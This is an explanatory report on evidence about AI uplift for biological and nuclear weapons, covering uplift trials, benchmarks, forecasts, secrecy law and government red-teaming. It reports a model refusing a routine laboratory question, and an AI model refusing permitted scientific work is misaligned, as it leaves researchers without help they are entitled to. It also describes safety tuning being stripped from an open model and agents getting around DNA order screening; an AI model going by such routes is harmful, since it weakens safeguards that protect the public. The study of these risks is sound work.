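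The signatories wanted the law to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material, or the machines that make it, to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify that customers are legitimate, and keep records so that investigators can trace a threat to its source. They did not ask for any rule on AI models. Many large suppliers already take these steps voluntarily, and some formed a consortium for the purpose in 2009. The signatories wanted Congress to act that session. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* notes that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill on such screening in February.

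The letter is weaker evidence of agreement about AI than the list of names suggests. It states that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", so a person who thinks chatbots add nothing to the danger could sign it. The signatories include Sayash Kapoor, whose 2024 paper found that the biological study it examined had not shown any added risk from open models. The proposal also concerns acquisition, where a model's advice matters least. If AI does make production easier, screening becomes more valuable, because it still works against somebody who has all the knowledge he needs.

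### The forecasters' probabilities

Most expert warnings include no estimate of how likely an attack is. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a news story carried by Wish Pittsburgh, and Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. About three-fifths of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The respondents estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

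The table gives the experts' median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

| Assumption | Median probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
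| Same as the previous row, with safeguards on models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

A constant yearly risk of 0.3% would amount to about 3% over a decade, and one of 1.5% to about 14%. The safeguards in the last row require the most capable models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules). They also require the major economies to make DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. The experts judged that these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, though nobody had yet tried this combination.

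Most respondents thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A later survey by the same institute gives a reason to doubt that o3's result had already raised the risk to 1.5%.

For that survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Work on it began after August 2025, when o3's result was already public, yet the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two groups are not strictly comparable, and some respondents may not have known about o3. Still, the second group did not treat the danger as five times greater because AI had passed a written test. Forecasters may also have pictured AI passing the test because it had become far more useful in every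 other way.

Estimates also varied widely around the median. In the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher, which is 200 times as much. The definition of a "human-caused" outbreak included laboratory accidents, so even an accurate forecast would overstate the risk of a deliberate attack.

Parry and colleagues had also asked respondents to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial before they came out, so some of the forecasts could be checked. The median respondent expected 27% of novices with AI models to complete three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual shares were about 5% and 7%. Virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 40% and 30%, while superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%. The samples were small, so the differences between the groups may be partly due to chance.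 Virologists may also have overestimated because people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner.

After seeing the results, 65 of the respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but they said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it.

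### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about how much tacit knowledge an attacker needs. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes the sceptical case that published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades, and that a chatbot that makes them easier to find removes an obstacle that was never the main one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote a book on the obstacles to making biological weapons, points to state programmes that ran into failure despite ample resources (interview in Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*).

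Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the usual example of a non-state group that tried and failed to make biological weapons. But in 1995 it released sarin, a nerve gas, on Tokyo trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Sceptics take the biological failure as a sign of how much skill the work demands. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* instead uses the case to illustrate where a chatbot's advice might have helped, while acknowledging that the cult also failed for other reasons.

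The sceptics' argument assumes that such groups failed because they lacked hands-on skill, and that a model cannot supply it. Aum Shinrikyo's failure cannot show that the second assumption is true, because the cult had no model to consult when something went wrong. The first assumption is also in doubt if the cult failed because of poor management or simple mistakes.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than safety assessments assume. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they derive a list of what a technical project needs to succeed, and claim that a language model can put each item into words. They then questioned three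 models from 2024 about recovering a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

This argument also holds only if success with explosives is evidence about work with viruses, although living material is less predictable than chemicals, and if a beginner can carry out accurate instructions. The Norwegian case shows that one determined man managed a difficult task without a laboratory career, but not how many others tried and failed. The models gave good answers in the transcripts, but this doesn't show that a novice could use them.

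The laboratory trial supports the sceptics on this last point, at least for the models of mid-2025. But a few beginners completed the tasks using only the internet, so the barrier is not absolute. An attacker might have more time than the trial's eight weeks, but would have to find his own materials, whereas the organisers supplied them in the trial.

### Interests and independence

Many people who testify about biological risk have something to gain from being believed. Amodei told the senators that criminals might repurpose open-source models, and his company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models and would benefit from limits on open ones. But he also asked for costly tests that would bind Anthropic, so self-interest does not fully explain his testimony. Executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA, signed the letter of June 2026, and a legal requirement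 to screen would impose that cost on competitors that now avoid it. The founders of Red Queen Bio, which tests models for AI companies, also signed. Developers who publish their models' weights, however, benefit when experts call the risk small.

This makes independent checking more important, though it doesn't make a claim false, and checking is hard in biology. Amodei described Anthropic's study only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings, so outsiders could not judge the work. The secrecy was sensible, since full results might have helped an attacker. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained that some of the most vocal people in 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

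The experts also belong to a small community, so their warnings are not independent of one another. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, signed the June letter, contributed to the Harvard report and told the Financial Times that scientists had not reached a consensus on the level of risk. Jason Matheny advised the Harvard project, and in 2023 Amodei cited the Senate testimony Matheny had given as head of RAND. The Forecasting Research Institute found some of its experts among people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity, and people who think the danger is negligible are less likely to attend those.

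## Biological weapons: benchmarks and trials with human participants

Experiments can settle part of the experts' disagreement by measuring how well people do related work with and without a model. Researchers have used three kinds of test, which give very different impressions of the danger.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Researchers give it to a model, and often to human specialists, and compare the scores. The test is easy to repeat when a new model appears, but it measures the model on its own, so it doesn't show whether a beginner using the model would think of the right question or notice a wrong answer.

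In a planning exercise, people use a model to write a plan for an attack, or for one stage of it, and specialists mark the plans. If a control group writes plans using only the internet, the difference in marks measures uplift. Nobody carries out the plans, so one that earns high marks might still fail in practice.

In a laboratory trial, participants do the physical work with safer substitutes for dangerous material, and the organisers count how many succeed. This comes closest to the production stage of a real attack, but it is slow, and companies have often replaced the tested models by the time the results come out.

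*BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark of dangerous biology requests that models should refuse, ranks the evidence in a similar order. It places practical research tasks closer to real uplift than tests of recall, and treats studies with human participants as the direct test of the threat model.

### Planning exercises from 2023 to 2025

The MIT study of October 2023, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), describes a hackathon with 17 participants. The researchers asked them to pose as openly malicious users and find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. They chose this virus because people today have some immunity to its descendants, and they estimated a roughly 95% chance that it would fail to spread.

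Participants questioned the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2, which refused almost every openly malicious request, and a version that outside developers had retrained for about $200 to stop refusing. In one to three hours, no participant collected everything on the researchers' checklist, though one came very close. The researchers then asked the retrained version about the missing items, and it supplied the information each time.

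But the researchers already knew what to ask, and they acknowledged that a skilled person could find enough in published sources to map out several routes. The study showed convincingly how cheaply a user can strip the safeguards from an open model, but it could not measure uplift because it had no control group. An even smaller exercise in 2023 also lacked a control group. It involved three groups of three or four students.

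RAND and OpenAI each added a control group in 2024. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, RAND took 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models and randomly assigned groups of them to use the internet alone or the internet with a model. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, 50 with doctorates in biology and 50 undergraduates.

Neither study found a statistically significant benefit, meaning one so large that chance alone would rarely produce it. In a small study, even a useful amount of help may not reach statistical significance, and RAND's participants worked in groups, so there were fewer plans to compare than participants. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic advantage from the models of the time than against a modest one.

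Anthropic's internal trial of Claude Opus 4, reported in May 2025, was also a planning exercise but had a different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe the task as acquiring a biological weapon and list the result as one factor in Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants and usually testing one model at a time.

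The participants only wrote plans, so the 2.53-fold improvement does not mean that 2.53 times as many people could carry out an attack. But such a large gain in planning is a good reason to stop ruling out that a model could seriously help novices, and Anthropic did not need more proof to act.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The benchmark with the most influence on these decisions is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio released in 2025. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting virology experiments, and are meant to test the practical judgement that textbooks leave out. Three dozen leading virologists took the test, answering questions in their own fields.

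The experts' average of 22% is well above what guessing would produce. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and the person must pick out all the true ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in sixteen, about 6%, and a ten-statement question almost never. The table combines scores from Zhang and colleagues with the range for models in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

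| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22.2% |
| Novices with AI models from 2025 | 27.7% |
| The newest models on their own, by 2026 | 55–61% |

OpenAI's o3 had already done better than 94% of the virologists in early 2025. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, this mattered because a company could use biology benchmark scores to help rule out danger only while models did worse than experts. Once models did better, their scores could no longer help rule out danger, but they did not prove it either.

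Newer benchmarks use longer tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are AI models that carry out a series of steps on a computer by themselves, on three tasks: programming laboratory robots, designing pieces of DNA for assembly, and getting around the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three, although the agents did less well where the work called for original reasoning. The result on supplier checks is relevant to the acquisition stage, where a model's help had seemed to matter least. It suggests that a law requiring these checks would also have to keep them up to date.

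The best models look less capable in another test from September 2026. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of working laboratories in drug discovery and genomics, gave agents the evidence available at the time, and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but seldom chose the right next one, even though their responses to a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

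The test has only 20 tasks, and each agent attempted each task once. Agents earned marks for agreeing with what one laboratory decided, which may not have been the only good choice. Still, the gap between knowing the facts and choosing the next step is relevant to novices because, unlike experts, they usually cannot supply the missing hint.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues studied how much of a model's ability passes to its user. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Most did one long computing task, either with AI or without it.

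The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high, at just over 17% compared with about 5%, which is still a large improvement. The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

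The novices also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The written results also depend on just ten people, and some participants had experience testing language models, which most beginners lack.

In the eighth set of tasks, a long exercise in virology design, novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which Zhang and colleagues suspect removed most of the model's advantage. If they are right, much of a model's benefit comes from finding and selecting the relevant information.

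On most benchmarks, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. The novices asked poor questions or did not know which answer to trust. Safeguards seem to have hindered the novices very little, since 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

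### The laboratory trial of 2025

The trial that surprised the forecasters took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' practical experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects.

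A computer program randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory.

Participants had five tasks, which together resembled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small amounts of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a type of virus common in research, and measure RNA. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

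Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome as the share of each group that completed all three central tasks (working with cells, assembling DNA and producing virus). Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions were counted as failures.

The results for single tasks were more favourable to AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended regularly, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group for 21 of them.

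### How the null result fits with an estimate of 1.4

Hong and colleagues also estimated, after the trial, that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. This estimate is compatible with the main result, in which the AI group did slightly worse, because both figures are uncertain and they measure different things.

The trial had only nine successes, so luck matters a great deal. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's (5.2% versus 6.6%), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling them.

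The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, far higher than the rates they saw. At the observed rates, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling the odds would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

Hong and colleagues' later estimate used more of the data, because it came from a single statistical model fitted to all five tasks. The plentiful results from the cell task could therefore inform the estimates for tasks at which hardly anybody succeeded. The model also accounted for differences in participants' skill. The estimated ratio for a typical task was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which means that under the model's assumptions the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying in that range. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%.

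The two figures also measure different outcomes, since the null result is for finishing three difficult tasks and the estimate is for succeeding at one. A model might help people somewhat with single tasks and still leave nearly all of them unable to finish all three. Both intervals include 1, meaning no effect, and both happen to end at 2.62, so neither fits well with AI making novices several times as successful. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

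The estimate deserves less weight than the registered result because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people succeeded. They tried other statistical models and got similar overall effects, which makes it less likely that the figure depends on their choice of model. The results suggest that the AI of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little in the laboratory.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares this trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues and infers that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results cannot be due to newer technology.

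### Wrong advice and newer models

A lack of tacit knowledge does not seem to fully explain why the novices in the trial failed. Keeping cells alive takes a practised eye and clean technique, yet far more people managed it than the researchers had expected. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right pieces and chemicals, which a model could in principle do for a novice, but the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the answers "looked plausible but were wrong".

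Specialists at SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, including on the choice of DNA pieces and assembly method.

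This makes the trial less reassuring about current models. If the main obstacle had been poor manual skill, a better chatbot would have changed little, but developers can correct bad advice simply by making their models better at biology. More accurate advice does not guarantee more successes, however, because novices have to ask for it and follow it. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, people who used the models more heavily did no better at the cell task, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

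A METR researcher helped run the trial, and METR wants a new one about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way. METR considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since it estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test alone cost about $0.4 million. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the best laboratory evidence is more than a year old.

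### What developers concluded in 2026

In November 2026, the AI company Reflection reported a planning exercise in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either an early version of Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. The plans written with Beam scored lower. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, though it acknowledges that the sample was small and that one result was an outlier.

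The exercise is better suited to showing that Beam adds little to the danger from Kimi K3 than to showing that neither model helps, which would have required a group with only the internet. Some plans scored zero, which gives Reflection's conclusion a little support. But the exercise has the weakness of any "post-AI" baseline, and Reflection ran it on its own model. The company has only begun laboratory trials.

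Anthropic has kept strengthening its safeguards as its models improve, which sometimes hinders ordinary scientists. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test in September in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused to research a routine laboratory technique. Anthropic told the user that the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. Four open models answered the same question, and a molecular biologist rated the best answers from two of them above the older Claude Opus 5's.

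The responses to this one harmless question show a limit to one company's caution, because anyone Claude refuses can ask an open model instead. They don't show how much any of these models would help an attacker. A closed model's safeguards reduce the overall danger only to the extent that open models are less useful for harmful work. Developers of open models therefore need good uplift studies at least as much as Anthropic does.

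Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria. The British government has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says the lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers could therefore provide as much as two-thirds of the lab's resources, so it will need firm rules to keep its findings independent of them.

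### The critique of 2024 and the later studies

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the evidence in December 2024 and concluded that it did not support popular fears. Its lead author, Aidan Peppin, and three of his twelve co-authors worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which would benefit from lighter rules. But the paper's objections to the research were specific enough to check against later evidence.

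They objected first to the lack of a control group in the most alarming work. Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both later included one. They also criticized small samples and unclear methods, citing Anthropic's report of "minor uplift" from Claude 3, which did not give the number of participants. The laboratory trial fully addressed these problems, but the developers' own exercises mostly have not.

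A more basic objection was that the studies tested only access to information. Peppin and his co-authors wanted researchers to examine every stage of an attack. The laboratory trial covered one more important stage, physical work, but left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Its participants also did the tasks separately, not as one project. No ethical experiment can test the release of a pathogen, so this objection will always hold to some degree.

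They also noticed that one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in most of the studies. The organisations involved have changed, but the field is still small. People from SecureBio worked on the MIT hackathon, the Virology Capabilities Test, the study by Zhang and colleagues, *ABC-Bench* and the analysis of the trial's conversations. Because their teams overlap, these five publications provide weaker confirmation than five independent ones would. The overlap does not make the findings wrong, and the conversation analysis partly explains why a benchmark from the same organisation did not predict the trial.

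The critique concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. The laboratory trial is broadly consistent with that conclusion for the models of mid-2025, but the planning and computer-based results count against it. The critique also predicted that capabilities would grow and called for better methods, so by its own reasoning, its conclusion is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

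### Biological design models

All these studies concern chatbots and other general-purpose models, not biological design models, which are specialist tools that might extend what experts can do. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, cite a count of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019.

A trial with novices reveals little about what experts could do with such tools, and there is less evidence on that question. In 2024, Peppin and his co-authors thought the danger was limited, because the predictions of even the best-known tool, AlphaFold, often proved unreliable when scientists tried to use them in drug design. They still recommended that researchers and governments pay more attention to specialised models and less to general-purpose ones.

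*Silicon meets DNA* describes later work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI models composed complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed bacteria. Such viruses do not infect people and are much simpler than most human pathogens, so the experiment does not show that anybody could design a human epidemic in this way.

Most of these tools have been too hard for novices to use without training. Lee and colleagues at RAND tested whether general-purpose agents might remove that barrier by operating the tools for the user. They asked seven AI models to choose the right tool for a given purpose, and many scored around 80%, but scores fell when the question described a realistic research problem. In two case studies, agents were able to run a tool for simple design and prediction tasks, but most could not do so consistently, and many of the failures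 came from mishandling data.

More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably improve the results, so an expert's instructions would not always have worked better than a beginner's. The closed models often refused questions about risky subjects, so their scores are a poor guide to what they could do without safeguards. The team tested agents working alone, so the study cannot show how much novices or experts would gain from using them.

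Trials with experts would be the natural next step, but METR expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates. Organisers of a novice trial can check whether participants completed a known procedure, but they would have no such standard for judging an expert's new design. A successful result could also be dangerous to publish.

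## Nuclear knowledge: secrecy law, historical cases and closed government tests

Researchers could test beginners in biology with safer substitutes and publish the scores. Nobody outside government can easily do the same for nuclear weapons, because American law treats information about their design as secret even when a private person works it out. A researcher who got a correct design from a model might break the law by publishing it. She would also struggle to find out whether it was correct, since the people who could tell her hold security clearances and are not allowed to discuss it.

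The case for this threat therefore rests on a statute, two episodes from the 1960s and 1970s, and a government agency's closed tests. The claim that a model could disclose weapons knowledge is different from the analogy that calls AI itself a "digital nuclear weapon".

### Information that is born secret

Nuclear information in the United States is secret from the start, whereas most government secrets begin as ordinary information that an official then decides to classify. Congress created the category for nuclear information, called Restricted Data, in 1946, as *Security Classification of Information* recounts, and kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

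Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition does not mention who produced the data or how. The government has therefore argued that it covers private work, and that such information is "born secret", or secret from the moment it exists. In a 1979 brief quoted in a New York Law Journal article, the government argued that a writer's "original work product" could still be Restricted Data.

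The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe the data will be used to injure the country or to give a foreign nation an advantage. It also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a person who is about to do this. Prosecutions are rare, partly because a public trial could reveal more secrets.

The government has rarely classified private work under the Act. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, once described SILEX, a uranium enrichment process, as the only case, but it published a correction after an Energy Department official recalled at least one more.

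### The Progressive case

Only one court has ruled directly on whether the doctrine can stop a private person from publishing. In 1979 The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and pieced the explanation together. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy did not keep the country safe.

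In February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction forbidding publication of the article while the case was pending. The defendants argued that any diligent person could find the facts in public sources. Warren accepted that some of them were public, but found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not and was more complete and accurate than anything in print. He also gave weight to the skill needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a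 photograph in Life magazine.

Warren knew of no earlier case in which an American court had stopped a publication in this way. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because the papers were historical and no specific statute covered them. He also cited a "disparity of risk", reasoning that wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war, whereas wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later.

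The government dropped the case before a final judgment because a newspaper, the Press Connection, had printed a letter on how the bomb works, making the information public. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, Morland's article came out that November. The magazine's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, describes how it resisted the government's attempt to end the case without a ruling.

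The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether the government may suppress nuclear information that a private person has worked out alone. Warren's decision does not bind other courts, and he made it before any trial, relying on written statements from experts who contradicted one another.

### What the doctrine implies for a model

A model that combined published physics into a working design would be doing much what Morland did. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson think a court would very likely find that such a model had communicated Restricted Data, even if all its sources were public.

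They also distinguish between closed and open models. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers could be born secret. If nuclear information is embedded in open weights and users can extract it, the weights themselves might be born secret.

The developer would also need to have had reason to believe the information would harm the country. Zhang and Henderson note that Warren largely inferred this from the article's danger. They add that AI companies have made this element easier to prove by warning publicly about CBRN risks.

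This argument is plausible, but it relies heavily on one preliminary ruling. The comparison with Morland is also imperfect, because he chose his facts and knew what he was publishing, whereas a developer does not know in advance what its model will write. A court would have to decide whether the developer, the user or neither had "communicated" the answer. The government would also have to show that the answer was accurate enough to matter. Models can give confident technical advice that is wrong, as the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial discovered.

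A court might also apply Warren's reasoning to SB 53's exclusion for public information. He held that scattered facts are not the same as a finished design. Under that reasoning, a developer could not use the exclusion merely because each fact had been published somewhere.

Zhang and Henderson doubt that states have much room to regulate nuclear information. They argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already reserve that power for the federal government and so override part of a state law such as California's vetoed SB 1047. This objection applies less to SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law.

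They want the federal government to set clear thresholds and a procedure for testing, because informal talks may work for a few large companies but not for smaller developers. They also question whether secrecy is still the right tool. If an ordinary person can use a model to reconstruct a secret, governments may do better to guard the later steps towards a weapon.

### The Nth Country Experiment

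In the early 1960s, American officials worried about how many more countries would get the bomb, and they called the unknown next one the "Nth country". The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, describes a secret experiment that followed at the government weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. More than a decade before the Progressive case, it tested whether a few capable physicists could design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources.

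The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The participants could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They had to avoid classified information and communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. They held security clearances from the start because any design they produced would be secret by law.

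Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A State Department notice later described the result as a workable design. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the report, told them that their device, which nobody built, would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

Outsiders cannot judge this success for themselves because government reviewers removed most of the report before its release, including the main conclusions and the list of public sources. The report also contained a critique by two other specialists, but the Nuclear Museum notes that the redactions leave their objections unclear. Frank ranked the participants in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded.

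Zhang and Henderson cite a less expert designer, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average student. In 1976 he designed a bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. His design is weaker evidence than the Livermore one, because the government's decision to classify it does not prove that it would have worked.

The experiment gives a rough baseline for judging the marginal risk from AI. If its result is sound, a government with a few excellent physicists could have produced a basic design in the 1960s without AI, so today's models would mainly save such a government time. A model might add more for a group with no physicists, but the experiment did not test such a group, so it cannot show how much.

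### Materials and industrial capacity

The main argument against the nuclear threat is that a lack of materials and industry, not of knowledge, stops people from building a bomb. The National Security Archive considers access to fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium used in a weapon, the most significant barrier. The Livermore report's estimates support this. Three young physicists had produced the design, but a plant to make the material would have cost about $60 million at the prices of the time and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Warren argued similarly that a hydrogen bomb takes large-scale industry and skilled scientists.

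History also partly supports this argument. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine, according to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), although many more countries have capable physicists. But treaties, alliances and lack of interest also kept countries from building weapons, so the small number does not prove that materials were the obstacle.

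Suppose, to use invented figures, that a terrorist group has a 0.1% chance of getting the fissile material and, if it does, a 30% chance of designing a weapon that works. Its overall chance is 0.03%. A model that raised the second figure to 90% would triple the overall chance, but only to 0.09%, because the material would still be hard to get. An attacker who wants to start an epidemic does not need a plant to produce fissile material, which is one reason not to treat CBRN weapons as a single threat.

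The argument is weaker when someone already has the material. For a group that had stolen it, design would be one of the main obstacles left. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Selden thought a terrorist group could succeed if it was "really technically savvy" and had ample resources. A country with a nuclear industry would gain less from a model, but Warren believed that even a partial explanation could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner.

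The obstacles of knowledge and materials overlap, because making the material also requires knowledge. Restricted Data covers the production of nuclear material as well as weapon design, and SILEX was an enrichment process. A model could in principle help a government trying to make material, although it could not build the plant.

Tacit knowledge is another obstacle, as it is in biology. Frank argued that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but passing on real understanding is much harder. The Livermore physicists produced only a paper design, so their success does not show how easily other people could have built the weapon.

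### A classifier built without sharing secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, can test models in ways that private researchers cannot. Its staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

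After a year of these tests, the two organisations began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the task as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

Both sides had information that they could not share. The NNSA had to protect classified facts, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. As Anthropic explained in August 2025, they solved the problem in four steps:

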